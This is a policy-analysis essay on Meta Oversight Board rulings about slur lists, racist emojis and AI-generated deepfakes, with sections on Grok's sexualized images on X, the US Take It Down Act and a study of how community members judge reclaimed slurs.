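| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Kenyans use the word widely during the general election, mainly for Kikuyu voters |
| September 2023 | Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission, a state body, says it has no plans to ban the word |
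| January 2024 | Meta lists it as a slur |
| June 2024 | The commission warns people not to use it for supporters of a different political ideology |
| February 2025 | Meta's software removes the comment about Gachagua's supporters |
| June 2025 | The Board selects the case and questions the listing |
| July 2025 | Meta delists the word and restores the comment, then begins its yearly audit of the Swahili lists |
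| December 2025 | The Board publishes its ruling |

Meta listed the word late, more than a year after the election that had made it popular, and the Board thought that even then it arguably no longer qualified. Meta then kept it on the list too long, after its meaning had widened.

Some delay is hard to avoid. After the regional study and the policy review, Meta has its public policy and communications teams consider local culture and government regulation before it lists a word. The posts that regional staff collect can only show how people used the word in the past, which matters a good deal for election slang but hardly at all for a slur with centuries of history.

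The audits are supposed to catch words whose meaning has changed. Meta's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), a case page updated with the company's reply in June 2025, describes them most fully. Operations staff and regional experts review each region's list and suggest words to add or remove. Content policy and public policy teams then review the suggestions and consult outside experts, including Trusted Partners, organizations that can report harmful content directly to Meta. The teams weigh the harm a word does against the legitimate speech a ban would remove. Meta says it runs extra audits around elections and during crises, in addition to the yearly ones, and its staff can request changes between audits.

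On that schedule, Meta should have audited the Swahili lists at least once between January 2024 and July 2025. It may have done so and kept the word, but it is quite plausible that it did no audit, because Meta told the Board that how often it audits depends on how it allocates its resources, including regional expertise. The 2025 audit might have caught the mistake if the Board had not found it first.

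Appeals could not expose the mistake either, since moderators keep rejecting them while a word stays listed. Meta has a system that flags when its banks of prohibited material may be catching harmless posts, but a similar system for listed words would not have worked here if it relied on successful appeals. Automatic removal may also hide evidence that a word's meaning has changed, because auditors who look only at posts still on the platform will miss many of the harmless uses that the software has already deleted.

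Meta has revised its lists in at least two other Board cases. After the Board selected the Arabic case, Meta audited one of the words, "z***l", and removed it from the general Arabic list but kept it on the list for the Maghreb. The Board never learned whether that audit was routine. Before Turkey's 2023 elections, according to the Oversight Board, Meta removed posts by three media organizations containing "İngiliz uşağı" ("servant of the British"). It later admitted that this political insult should never have been on the list. One organization could not post for 24 hours, and another could not livestream for three days. Meta was already auditing its Turkish lists at the time, so of the three cases, this one best supports the view that audits work without prompting from the Board.

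Consulting more outsiders should help, and Meta has started to involve Trusted Partners earlier. According to its report, by the end of 2025 Meta had asked partners in high-risk countries to recommend words to add to its lists, and planned to consult them on contested words later. Asking for additions first could lengthen the lists, because an organization that deals with abuse every day will readily think of missing slurs but has less reason to notice that an old entry has become harmless.

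### A Polish word missing from the list

Meta can also make the opposite mistake and leave a word off its slur list. Before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, the Polish far-right alliance Confederation posted a meme of Prime Minister Donald Tusk looking through a peephole while a Black man walks up behind him. The text called the man a "murzyn" brought in by the European Union's migration pact. About 170,000 people saw or scrolled past the meme. Ten users reported it, but Meta left it up.

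Meta considered adding "murzyn" to its Polish slur list in 2023 but decided against it because it regarded the word as historically neutral, and because the word's similarity to others could lead to over-removal. The majority in the Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) disagreed. The Polish Language Council had called the word archaic and pejorative in 2020, the main dictionaries now mark it as offensive, and Black people in Poland had campaigned against it. The majority told Meta to remove the meme and recommended adding the word to the list.

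Meta ran the word through its listing process and decided to treat it as a proxy term instead. Meta removes a proxy term only when the post attacks the people the term refers to. The Board's majority had said that Meta's rules would have allowed the meme without the slur, so a similar new meme would apparently stay up, even though the Board had ordered Meta to take the original down. Meta nevertheless marked the recommendation as implemented in part and complete.

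Treating the word as a proxy is still a reasonable compromise if many Poles do use it neutrally. It spares an elderly speaker who means no harm, and would also have spared "tugeges" in a comment about gullible voters. But it doesn't address the majority's objection that the word itself demeans people, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

### Monkey emojis in Brazil and Ireland

Neither of the emoji posts from May 2025 contained a slur that software could find. The Brazilian post showed a scene from the film *The Hangover* in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. The user labelled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid", added text about boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football, and used a single monkey emoji as the caption. Meta eventually concluded that the joke compared Black Brazilian players to the monkey. The post had more than 22,000 views and 12 reports. In the Irish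 comment, the user looked forward to "fun" with monkeys in the street, and 62 people reported it.

The Oversight Board found that Meta's classifiers identified both posts as possible violations. They then classified the Brazilian post as harmless and could not confidently recognize the Irish comment as English, so they took no action on either. Users reported the posts, but Meta did not prioritize them for human review. When those users appealed, human reviewers kept both posts up. Meta removed them in July 2025, after the Board had selected the cases.

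The human errors are harder to excuse than the classifiers'. In its internal guidance, Meta lists the monkey and banana among the emojis people use to compare others to animals, and tells reviewers to read the surrounding post and comments. Anyone who did that in the Irish case would have found a video about teenagers shouting a racist slur at a Black woman. Meta blamed ambiguous context, incomplete reviews, misapplied guidance, and problems with language and tools. "Incomplete review" is probably the most telling of these, though Meta didn't explain what the reviewers had left out.

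Emojis are common in racist abuse. The Board cites a study of more than 3,000 explicitly abusive tweets sent to footballers in 2020, conducted by the English and Welsh players' union and the data company Signify. Of these tweets, 56% were racist, and 29% of the racist ones used emojis.

The Board's main recommendation was that Meta audit and periodically update the training data for its Hateful Conduct systems. The data should include posts with emojis in all languages, emoji uses that break the rules, and new hateful uses as they appear. The Board will consider this done once Meta shares detailed results of the first audit and lists the resulting improvements. It also asked Meta to watch for emoji abuse around major sporting events, and repeated an earlier request for prompts that let users correct a post themselves.

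Better data would probably help, but only with part of the problem. Language detection failed on the Irish comment, so more examples of racist emojis might have made no difference. To understand the Brazilian post, a classifier would have to look beyond the emoji and connect a film scene, two football clubs, a line of text and a history of racist abuse in stadiums, which mattered more than the emoji itself.

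Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025), updated in April 2026, promises to implement the recommendation in full. It then says that Meta's training data already includes hateful emojis in many languages and that Meta generally updates the data daily. But new data can still contain errors, because Meta's classifiers learn from human decisions, and here the reviewers had marked two racist posts as acceptable. If those decisions entered the training data before July, the classifiers learned the same mistake. Meta also plans to train classifiers on its newer AI's decisions, which could pass on that system's errors.

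Meta agreed to consider sharing "relevant insights" from an audit with the Board in confidence, but did not promise to publish the results. The Board had also requested a similar review of the video classifiers for Meta's rule on dangerous organizations, which the company had recently completed. Meta said that review confirmed that the training data covered a broad range of countries and types of violation. It gave no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how well the classifiers handle any particular language.

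### Why the errors ran in opposite directions

Meta removed too much in the slur cases and too little in the emoji cases. Much of the difference comes from what its systems do when they lack context. Meta leans toward removing listed slurs, but it does not treat any emoji as a violation in itself. To avoid wrongful takedowns, its classifiers also prioritize explicit violations. A reviewer who misses a post's context will therefore tend to remove a reclaimed slur and leave up a racist emoji.

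Both defaults make some sense. People mostly use the monkey emoji innocently, so presuming guilt would be absurd. Meta presumably believes that most uses of a listed slur are insults, but it publishes no figures to confirm this for any word, and the proportion can change, as it did for "tugeges". The choice of default can matter more than anything a reviewer notices in the post. In the Polish case, the reviewers had no listed word to act on, and the rest of the meme broke no rule.

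Meta's defaults are also inconsistent. The ruling that covered "murzyn" also dealt with a German post saying that the country needed no more "gang rape specialists". Meta's guidance allows such an accusation against immigrants when it is unclear whether the writer means more than half of them. The Board's majority wanted writers to make clear that they meant a minority. Meta replied that this could place an undue burden on users to explain themselves, although it places the same burden on anyone who reclaims a slur.

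Both errors can harm members of the same groups. A gay user may have a post removed because it discusses an insult used against him, then find a coded insult under his next post. Making the whole system stricter or more lenient would reduce one error but increase the other.

### Disagreements with the Board

The Board's interpretations are also open to dispute, sometimes among its own members. In the Polish case, a minority accepted that "murzyn" may be offensive but found that this was not enough for a ban. Meta defines slurs as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation", and the minority wanted evidence that use of the word had been, and still was, intrinsic to discrimination or violence. Some familiar slurs might not meet such a demanding standard. But the minority had a point, because "inherently" is difficult to apply to any word that some people use without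 hostility.

The Board later faced this difficulty itself in the Kenyan ruling, where it argued that "tugeges" did not belong on a banned list because not all of its uses cause harm. That test would also stop Meta from listing any reclaimed slur, or "murzyn", which some Poles still consider neutral. A better reason to treat the two words differently is how often people use each one to demean. The Board said that online use of "murzyn" was overwhelmingly derogatory, whereas many Kenyans used "tugeges" to criticize political loyalty, but it gave no count for either word.

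Kenyan opinion was also less settled than the outcome suggests. The Board emphasized that the cohesion commission had never classed "tugeges" as hate speech. But the commission grew more worried between its two statements, and in June 2024 it called the word hurtful and dehumanizing. It was warning against using the word for political opponents, though, which supports the Board's view that the meaning had widened. The Board received only four public comments, two of them from Sub-Saharan Africa. The Legal Journal on Technology's *Public Comment* (2025) called Meta's translation, "retarded Kikuyu", an extreme misinterpretation, but also warned that Kenya's history of ethnic violence made hate speech dangerous there.

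In the emoji ruling, the Board said that both posts clearly violated Meta's rules. That seems right for the Irish comment. The Brazilian video needs more explanation. The Board said it was "inciting likely and imminent discrimination and hostile action", which is hard to support because the video was a film joke that didn't call for any action. The Board didn't need that claim, since Meta's rule forbids the comparison whether or not it incites anyone.

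Some outside criticism is more about politics than interpretation. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative American campaign group, accused the Board of endorsing censorship in several rulings of April 2025. It was then shocked that the one removed post the Board wanted restored was a drag performance containing a reclaimed slur. The group did not explain why free speech should cover the other posts but not this one. The ruling was fairly ordinary, because Meta's policy expressly allows self-referential slurs.

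### What appealed cases can show

These cases are good evidence of how a failure happens, because the Board can follow one post through software, reports, reviewers and appeals and find the points where somebody could have stopped the error. The record still has gaps. Meta doesn't know why its Arabic reviewers disagreed, and it could not confirm whether the Irish commenter had received a notice about the comment because it keeps some data for only 30 days.

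These rulings are poor evidence of how often moderation fails, because the Board picks its few cases for their importance, not at random. The five posts restored in 2026 would look the same whether Meta had wrongly removed 50 such posts that year or 50,000. Counting rulings also can't show whether Meta wrongly removes posts more often than it wrongly leaves them up. Wrongly leaving posts up may well be the less visible problem, because the author of a removed post receives a notice and has an obvious reason to appeal, while a reader who sees a hateful emoji has to be offended enough to report it and then to appeal when Meta does nothing.

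The Board's own research on the monkey emoji has a similar limit. It covered only the most popular posts, and a widely shared prank video may have little in common with a comment aimed at one person.

To estimate over-removal, people who know the language and the community would need to judge a random sample of posts that Meta removed for listed slurs. The share that fits an exception is the error rate for that sample. Estimating under-removal would require a separate sample of posts that stayed up. When the Oversight Board asked for accuracy figures on Meta's hate speech exceptions, Meta objected that it had no easily identifiable sample of posts covered by them. That objection is not very convincing for slurs, since the listed word is what marks the post for removal. Meta has since launched a first version of a new system for measuring enforcement accuracy, but by June 2026 the Board had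 still received no data from it.

Meta's referrals can bring the Oversight Board cases that no user would have appealed. *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), which the Board announced on December 2, concerns an Instagram account that Meta had permanently disabled in February. The account's name contained a racial slur and a reference to Jewish people, and its profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement. It had posted nothing else, and its owner did not appeal. A name gives a reviewer even less context than a short comment, and a performer might use a slur in a stage name. Meta says it may disable an account over a slur in its name if the broader context shows an intent to break the rules. The picture supplied that context here, but the Board has yet to rule on how much context Meta should require.

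## Rulings and new rules on AI-generated abuse

Slurs can change meaning while their spelling stays the same, but rules about faked pictures and videos go out of date when people find new ways to produce the same harm. A rule that describes the old method will miss the new one. Meta has run into this problem several times with deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, videos or recordings of real people saying or doing things they never said or did.

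### The Biden video

In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip of President Joe Biden and his adult granddaughter. In the original footage, from the 2022 midterm elections, he put an "I Voted" sticker above her chest, where she had told him to, and kissed her on the cheek. The clip looped the moment his hand touched her, so that he seemed to be groping her, and the caption called him a "sick pedophile".

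Meta's 2020 policy on manipulated media forbade a video only if someone had used AI to make or alter it and it showed a person saying words they had not said. The Biden clip was edited without AI and faked an action rather than speech. The Oversight Board therefore agreed in February 2024 that Meta could leave it up, and also thought the loop too obvious to fool the average user. But it called the policy incoherent, since people can make misleading videos with the editing tools on any phone. It asked Meta to cover audio and faked actions, drop the AI requirement, and name the harms it wanted to prevent, such as interference with voting. It also wanted Meta to label manipulated media that broke no other rule instead of removing it.

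The day after the ruling, Meta promised to label images that carried industry-standard signs of AI generation. According to Media Matters, an American media watchdog, the company could not yet detect AI video or audio and planned to let users disclose it. In April 2024 Meta accepted most of the Board's advice. It agreed to stop removing posts solely for breaking the old policy and to put a more prominent label on digitally created or altered media with a "particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public" on an important matter.

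The new test describes a harm, so it can apply to a simple edit as well as a deepfake. But "particularly high" leaves Meta a lot of room to do nothing. One user posted a manipulated protest video during the political crisis that followed the March 2025 extradition of Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines. Meta gave it no high-risk label, but the Oversight Board decided in *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label* that it should have.

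### The "photoshop" rule

The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) dealt with two nude images. One resembled an Indian public figure and came from an Instagram account that posted only AI-made pictures of Indian women. The other showed an American public figure being groped, and a user had posted it in a Facebook group for AI creations. Meta initially left the first up and removed the second. The Board wanted both removed, and by then Meta agreed.

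Both images broke Meta's ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings". Meta's reviewers could apply the ban to AI images because Meta internally took the phrase to mean pictures that somebody had sexualized in a way the target probably would not want. Users had more trouble finding the rule. The RATI Foundation, an Indian charity that helps victims get such images taken down, told the Board that it had never heard of the ban. It had been reporting them as nudity or sexual exploitation, while Meta kept the rule under bullying. This is good evidence that a badly named category does practical harm, because people whose work includes reporting these images were choosing the wrong category.

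Meta's other rules did not fit the images well either. Its ban on sharing intimate images without consent required, among other things, that the image be "non-commercial or produced in a private setting". That condition makes sense for a leaked photograph, but an AI image has no setting because nobody took the picture. The rule also required a sign that consent was missing, such as a vengeful caption or press reports of a leak. Meta's nudity policy banned close-ups of bare buttocks, but the Indian image, which showed the woman from behind, was not a close-up.

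The Board recommended moving the "photoshop" rule into the policy on sexual exploitation and replacing "derogatory" with "non-consensual" and "photoshop" with a general term for manipulated media. It did not suggest labels this time, because the harm comes from people seeing the image, whether or not they believe it is real. The Board also considered presuming that all intimate images were shared without consent, but decided that this would remove too many permitted images.

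Meta had changed a related rule in May 2024, two months before the ruling. Its nudity policy now covers all "photorealistic imagery", and reviewers who are unsure whether an image is photorealistic presume that it is. They no longer have to work out whether a camera or a computer produced it. But the policy is still about nudity, so it would still have allowed the Indian image.

Meta kept using the old "photoshop" wording for at least a few months. In August 2024 a user put the faces of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz, then running for president and vice president, on a poster for the film *Dumb and Dumber* in which the two characters pinch each other's nipples. Meta removed the image as derogatory sexualized photoshop and restored it after the user appealed to the Oversight Board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta Oversight Board greenlights ‘satirical’ image of Harris-Walz removed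 by platform*. The Board treated the case as over-removal of satire. The wording, which named too narrow a set of tools, was therefore also applied to too wide a range of images.

Two years after the first ruling, the Oversight Board was still asking Meta to put consent first. Its June 2026 decision, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, concerned an Instagram video that impersonated a woman who was not a public figure. The video showed her adjusting her dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames (Engadget, *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*). A friend of hers reported it, but Meta found no breach of its nudity policy and only restricted the video by age, according to *Consent at the Centre* by the human rights group WITNESS. The Board ordered the video removed and called such impersonations "non-consensual by default" (MLex, *Meta must bolster moderation of deepfakes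 of non-public figures, Oversight Board says*, 2026). It also asked Meta to give all users a reporting form that lists deepfake intimate images. The form was then available only to residents of Texas and Florida.

### The Scottish councillor

Sexual images at least had their own rule. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a realistic video of a Labour Party councillor in Scotland saying that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women", because white people do that too. She had never said this, and the video was apparently AI-generated, with sound that did not quite match her face. It was in an album with a seemingly genuine photograph naming her and other women at a protest against the far right, and a caption accusing her of tax evasion. The councillor and one other person reported the video, but Meta never sent it to a human reviewer.

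After the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta's experts decided the video broke no rule and needed no AI label. On September 17, 2026, the Board overturned that decision in *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) after considering three policies.

Meta's Hateful Conduct policy protects refugees from accusations of violent crime. Meta argued that the sentence accused only some refugees. The majority of the Board read it as accusing refugees as a whole of serious crime and predatory sexual behavior, and ordered the video removed. A minority thought the video attacked the politician's supposed opinions, and wanted a higher threshold for removing political speech.

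The sentence partly supports both readings. "They" refers to refugees without qualification, which helps the majority. But the fake councillor then says that white people do the same, and nobody would take this as a claim about all or even most white people. If both halves of the sentence make the same kind of claim, Meta's reading is more natural. The majority's better argument is based on how the joke works. It ridicules the councillor for excusing something, and the ridicule fails unless the audience already associates refugees with rape. That is a reasonable inference, but it would also apply to many crude cartoons about immigration.

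Under its misinformation policy, Meta removes false claims only if they are likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician*, none of Meta's Trusted Partners had flagged the video as dangerous, and the councillor was not up for election in 2026. The majority agreed that the video did not meet this standard for removal, but said it should have carried a "High Risk AI" label. One minority preferred the milder "AI Info" label. Another would have removed the video as misinformation, partly because the harm was grave and Meta applies few AI labels in practice.

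The second minority was right to doubt a remedy that Meta seldom uses. But it would be odd to remove one user's post because Meta had failed to label other people's. The majority's position seems better if Meta applies the labels.

Meta's reasons for refusing any label were weak. It said that the video had appeared outside an election or crisis, had drawn little engagement and was satirical. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) adds that the video seemed to be meant as comedy. But the album and video had more than 5,000 views, which is not trivial for a local politician, and viewers who think the video is real are misled even if it was meant as comedy. In a separate case about a Hungarian politician, EFCSN's *Public comment by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network* argued that neither satire nor distance from an election should exempt AI content from labels.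 It called for an informative label wherever there is a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public.

Meta's Bullying and Harassment policy has a rule against "unwanted manipulated imagery", which sounds like exactly what happened to the councillor. But Meta does not apply the rule to adult public figures, and it counts an elected councillor as one. The Board accepted this, and its summary records no dissent on the point. There is a good reason to give politicians less protection, since they could otherwise use a harassment rule to remove mockery. That reason is less convincing for a councillor than for a president. The Board itself observed that local politicians often lack the resources to respond to deepfakes.

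By this stage only one ground for removal was left. A stranger had used the councillor's face and voice to make her appear to express an opinion she found repellent, but no rule that led to removal covered that harm. The fake words happened to mention refugees, whom the Hateful Conduct policy protects, so the Board removed the video on their behalf.

If the fake councillor had instead admitted to taking bribes from a builder, the video would probably have stayed up, at most with a label, because the argument about refugees would no longer have applied. Yet the impersonation would have been just as complete and perhaps worse for her career. If the user had used AI to undress her, the rule on sexualized images would have protected her, because it covers public figures too. The rules therefore protect a councillor less from fake statements than from fake sexual images. That difference may be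 defensible, since sexual images do severe damage even when nobody believes them, but it leaves a large gap.

### The health campaigner

On the same day, the Board ruled on a manipulated video of a young Muslim woman who had appeared on the news as a volunteer for a women's health campaign. Kitson (2026), in *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security*, reports that the woman wanted better education on menstrual health. In the video, she introduces herself as the holder of a new official health post, exercises at a gym, and gives diet advice while eating junk food. Commenters mocked her weight and her hijab. The video was one of a series of manipulated images and videos of her, some of which drew tens of millions of views across several platforms.

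She was not a public figure, so the rule on unwanted manipulated imagery protected her in principle. The Oversight Board's *Board to Analyze AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* sets out why Meta still left the video up:

- The woman had not reported the post herself, as the rule requires.
- The rule was meant for changes to how a person looks, such as her face or body, and not for false pictures of what she is doing.
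- The video contained no explicit statement that her appearance was inferior, which a separate bullying rule forbids.

The second reason has a similar flaw to the old Biden policy, which covered false speech but not false actions. This policy covers only a person's altered appearance, so it misses both. That limit may have seemed sufficient when most manipulated pictures of private people were retouched photographs, but it makes little sense now that a user can produce a whole video of someone doing things she never did.

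The requirement that the person shown report the video herself has a better rationale. Friends often make silly videos of each other, and a stranger can't easily tell whether the person shown minds, whereas her own report settles it. But the requirement also means that she has to find each copy, and AI makes it easy to produce more. In this case, the context gave a reviewer plenty of evidence that she would object, since the video distorted her work and the commenters were ridiculing her.

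The Board ordered Meta to remove the video under the bullying policy. This ruling fits the harm better than the one on the councillor, because the removal protects the woman shown in the video. In *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), Meta promised to comply within seven days. *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Board co-chair Pamela San Martin as saying that people increasingly use deepfakes to harass women and silence them in public debate.

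### Grok and the law

Meta's cases concern images that users brought to the platform, whereas on X the platform's own tool made the images. That tool was Grok, an AI chatbot that xAI, then X's parent company, had built into X. In July 2025 xAI released a new version of its image and video generator with a "spicy" mode that loosened the limits on adult content. Duong (2026) recounts in *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*, written for Open Terms Archive, that from December 2025 media and regulators reported that people were persistently using these tools to make sexually suggestive images of young women and girls and sharing them on X.

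Many of these images showed women in bikinis or underwear, which a nudity rule may well allow. In the 2024 case on explicit images, WITNESS had already warned the Oversight Board about a category based on nudity, citing a deepfake of a Bangladeshi politician in a bikini. Such an image might do serious damage in one country and attract little notice in another, but in either country the woman can object that she never consented to it.

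In mid-January 2026, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Limiting the tool was more effective than banning posts, because X could prevent images that it would otherwise have to find and remove. X also revised its published rules in the UK on January 27. The new text describes how automated systems protect children, links to complaint forms under Britain's Online Safety Act, and uses the phrase "content harmful to children" seven more times than before. Most of these changes concern what children might see, and they do little for adult women or children who are depicted in fake pictures.

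Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on January 12, and the European Commission was investigating the same problem by the end of the month. In June 2026 the Oversight Board's *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes* still described X as facing scrutiny over such images. By then the European Union had agreed to prohibit AI systems that generate intimate images without consent, including "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs. India, the UK and Spain were preparing rules for platforms.

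In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that host user posts have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or someone authorized to act for them, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforces the platforms' duties.

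The deadline is a large improvement on the Indian case of 2024, when Meta's system closed the report because nobody had reviewed it within 48 hours. But the Act protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, and gives the uploader no formal procedure for objecting, so a cautious company will remove images before establishing whether they are unlawful. The Act also covers only nudity and sexual acts, so it would not help with most bikini images, or with the woman whose underwear showed for a few frames. It would not help the councillor or the campaigner either.

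### Naming the technology or naming the harm

The Biden ruling is the clearest argument against writing rules around a technology. Such rules miss fakes made by other means and need revision whenever the tools change. Rules could name the harm instead, but it is hard to find a single harm that gives the right answer every time. The table compares five of the Board's cases.

| Post | Made with AI? | Likely to fool viewers? | What the Board wanted |
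|---|---|---|---|
| Looped Biden clip | No | No | Leave up |
| Nude image of Indian public figure | Yes | Less likely, as the account said its images were AI-made | Remove |
| Harris and Walz on a film poster | Unknown | No | Leave up |
| Scottish councillor | Apparently | Quite possibly | Remove, as an attack on refugees |
| Health campaigner | Yes | Perhaps | Remove, as bullying |

A rule against deception would leave the Indian image up if the account was honest about using AI, while a rule based on consent would remove it. But presumably none of the people in the table had agreed to their portrayal, so a rule based on consent alone would also remove the film poster and most other satire of politicians. Consent works as a test for sexual images because very few people would accept a stranger making sexual images of them, but it works badly for political ridicule, which people don't need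 permission to make.

The better rules therefore specify both a type of content and a harm. Lack of consent should be enough to remove a sexualized image of a real person, whatever tool produced it, with some allowance for obvious satire. Platforms should judge fabricated words and actions mainly by whether viewers are likely to believe them, and a label will often be enough. They also need a rule that lets them remove a fabrication used to humiliate a particular person, as in the campaigner's case.

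Naming the technology is still useful in some cases. AI labels have to mention AI, and a law against nudification apps has to describe the apps. Signs of AI generation can also be evidence of a harm without being part of its definition, as in the Board's advice to treat them as a sign that consent is missing. The American law is a reasonable compromise because its definition of a fake includes both AI and "any other computer-generated or technological means", which would cover an ordinary photo editor.

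This also makes sense of an apparent change in the Board's position. In 2024 it told Meta not to treat AI fakes differently from other fakes. In March 2026, the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), on a fabricated video of an attack on Israel, asked for a new, separate set of rules on AI-generated content. The two positions are compatible if the separate rules deal with labels and records of where a video came from. If the rules also decided what Meta removes, Meta would return to its 2020 policy, and a simple edit made without AI could again escape removal. The first reading seems likelier, since the Oversight Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* lists helping users identify deceptive AI content and improving labels among its requests.

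The Board's proposals of September 2026 would fill part of the gap. As Kitson describes them, Meta would show labeled high-risk content lower in feeds, punish accounts that repeatedly share deceptive AI content, and widen the rule on unwanted manipulated imagery to cover false words and actions. But the wider rule would protect private individuals, and the councillor is a public figure, so a new fake of her that left refugees out would get a label at most. Meta could let minor officials report realistic fakes of themselves, as private people can, and exempt obvious parody. Some councillors would use this to complain about fair mockery, so a reviewer would still have to judge whether viewers could mistake the video for the real person.

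## How members of targeted groups read reclaimed slurs

Moderators have to decide whether a post reclaims a slur or uses it to insult people. Researchers often look for the right answer by asking members of the targeted group to label posts, but the members frequently disagree, and no member can answer for all the others.

### Pride, camaraderie and irony

*Slur Reclamation* (Jusińska, 2021) explains two kinds of reclamation that the philosopher Robin Jeshion distinguished in 2020. In pride reclamation, people use the word to express pride in belonging to the group and offer it to everyone as a suitable name. The usual example is "queer". Activists handed out flyers titled "Queers Read This" at New York's 1990 pride parade, and the word is now a common umbrella term. In insular reclamation, members use the word among themselves to express camaraderie in the face of oppression, and they don't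 invite outsiders to use it. The usual example is the n-word. The speaker's identity therefore matters much more for the n-word than for "queer".

Jeshion thinks a reclaimed slur gains a second meaning and may keep both for a long time. Claudia Bianchi, another philosopher, explains reclamation without any new meaning. She thinks speakers echo the bigot's use of the word while making clear, often through irony, that they reject it. Jusińska combines the two views, arguing that ironic uses come first and can give the word a new meaning once enough people imitate them.

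On either account, readers may not be able to tell from the text alone which use the speaker intends. In one of Bianchi's examples, a gay man tells a gay friend that he is sure a new colleague is an f-word. The friend understands that he is mocking homophobia, but a stranger who overheard could easily take the remark as an insult. Most readers of a public post are in the stranger's position, without the tone of voice or shared history that would make the irony obvious.

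Knowing who wrote the post would help, though perhaps less than many people assume. Cepollaro and López de Sa (2022) argue in *Who Reclaims Slurs?* that outsiders can also reclaim slurs in special circumstances, so the rule that only group members can do so is an approximation. Bianchi allows for this too, but only for selected outsiders in settings where nobody could mistake their attitude, and a social media platform is rarely such a setting.

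Readers may object to a reclaimed slur even when they understand the speaker's intention. Davis and McCready (2020), in *The Instability of Slurs*, distinguish derogation, which listeners infer from the speaker's attitudes, from offense, which comes from the history and social attitudes the word brings to mind. A gay reader can accept that a post is affectionate and still find the word painful.

### The IYKYK study

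Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested how far members of three communities agree. From about 12,000 tweets, they selected 100 for each of three slurs: the f-word, used against gay people; the n-word, used against Black people; and the b-word, used against women. They recruited annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three networks for people in AI research. They hoped for 15 annotators per slur, but only 21 people finished the task, seven of whom also gave interviews.

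Six people labeled the f-word posts, nine labeled the b-word posts, and another six labeled the n-word posts. One passage in the paper reverses the f-word and b-word numbers, but other passages match the numbers above, as do the label totals of 600 answers per question for the f-word and 900 for the b-word.

Annotators answered seven questions about each post. They identified the kind of reclamation, whether the use was derogatory, whom it targeted, and its main and secondary context. They then said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech if the author belonged to the group, and whether they would want this if the author did not.

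The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for lucky matches:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An agreement score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than random answers would produce, and a negative score means less than that. Chance and colleagues count 0.80 as high. Their average scores across the seven questions were 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. The table shows the two questions about reporting, with percentages calculated from the published totals.

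| Slur | Alpha, author in the group | Alpha, author outside it | Answers favoring a report, author in the group | Answers favoring a report, author outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 0.17 | 0.24 | 29% | 56% |
| n-word | 0.17 | −0.06 | 24% | 54% |
| b-word | 0.20 | 0.25 | 41% | 56% |

Across the three slurs, annotators' agreement about reporting averaged an alpha of 0.18 when they imagined an insider as the author and 0.15 when they imagined an outsider. The n-word accounts for all of this small difference. For the other two slurs, agreement was higher with an imagined outsider, so the averages don't show that insiders' posts are generally easier to judge.

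Even when alpha is low, annotators can agree about most posts. With 24% of answers in favor of reporting insiders' n-word posts, two random answers would differ about 37% of the time. An alpha of 0.17 implies that annotators differed about 30% of the time, so a typical pair agreed on roughly 70% of these posts, usually that they should not be reported. For outsiders' n-word posts, the same calculation gives about 47% agreement, slightly below the 50% expected from coin tosses.

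Annotators had particular trouble with Jeshion's distinction. All the annotators for a given slur agreed on the kind of reclamation in only 3–7% of posts, and when they did agree, the answer was nearly always "neither." The low agreement may reflect the question more than the communities, because Jeshion devised her categories to describe how a word changes over many years, and a single tweet may not contain enough information to place it in one of them.

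### What made annotators report a post

To learn what influenced reporting, Chance and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the annotators' answers. The model most often used whether the post's author belonged to the group, followed by signs such as whether the use was derogatory and whether the author aimed the word at themselves. It is unsurprising that group membership was so prominent, because the researchers entered each post twice and changed only the author's assumed membership and the annotator's answer.

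In a separate analysis, annotators were more likely to change their answer according to who was speaking when they considered a post pride reclamation. With the n-word, they were also more likely to do so when the post quoted or discussed the slur, whereas discussing the f-word made a change less likely. Meta's exception for quoting a slur to condemn it applies to any speaker, so it may be more permissive than some of these annotators would like. The evidence is thin, since the researchers say the results are not statistically significant, although their table marks several as significant.

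They also compared the annotators with the Perspective API, a widely used tool that scores text for toxicity. For each post, they measured the gap between the tool's "identity attack" score and the share of annotators who would report the post. The average gap was 0.30 when annotators imagined an insider and 0.22 when they imagined an outsider. For the n-word, the gap was 0.42 for insiders and 0.14 for outsiders, and the tool scored every n-word post at 0.40 or higher. The two gaps were almost the same for the f-word, and for the b-word the tool was slightly closer to the judgments about insiders.

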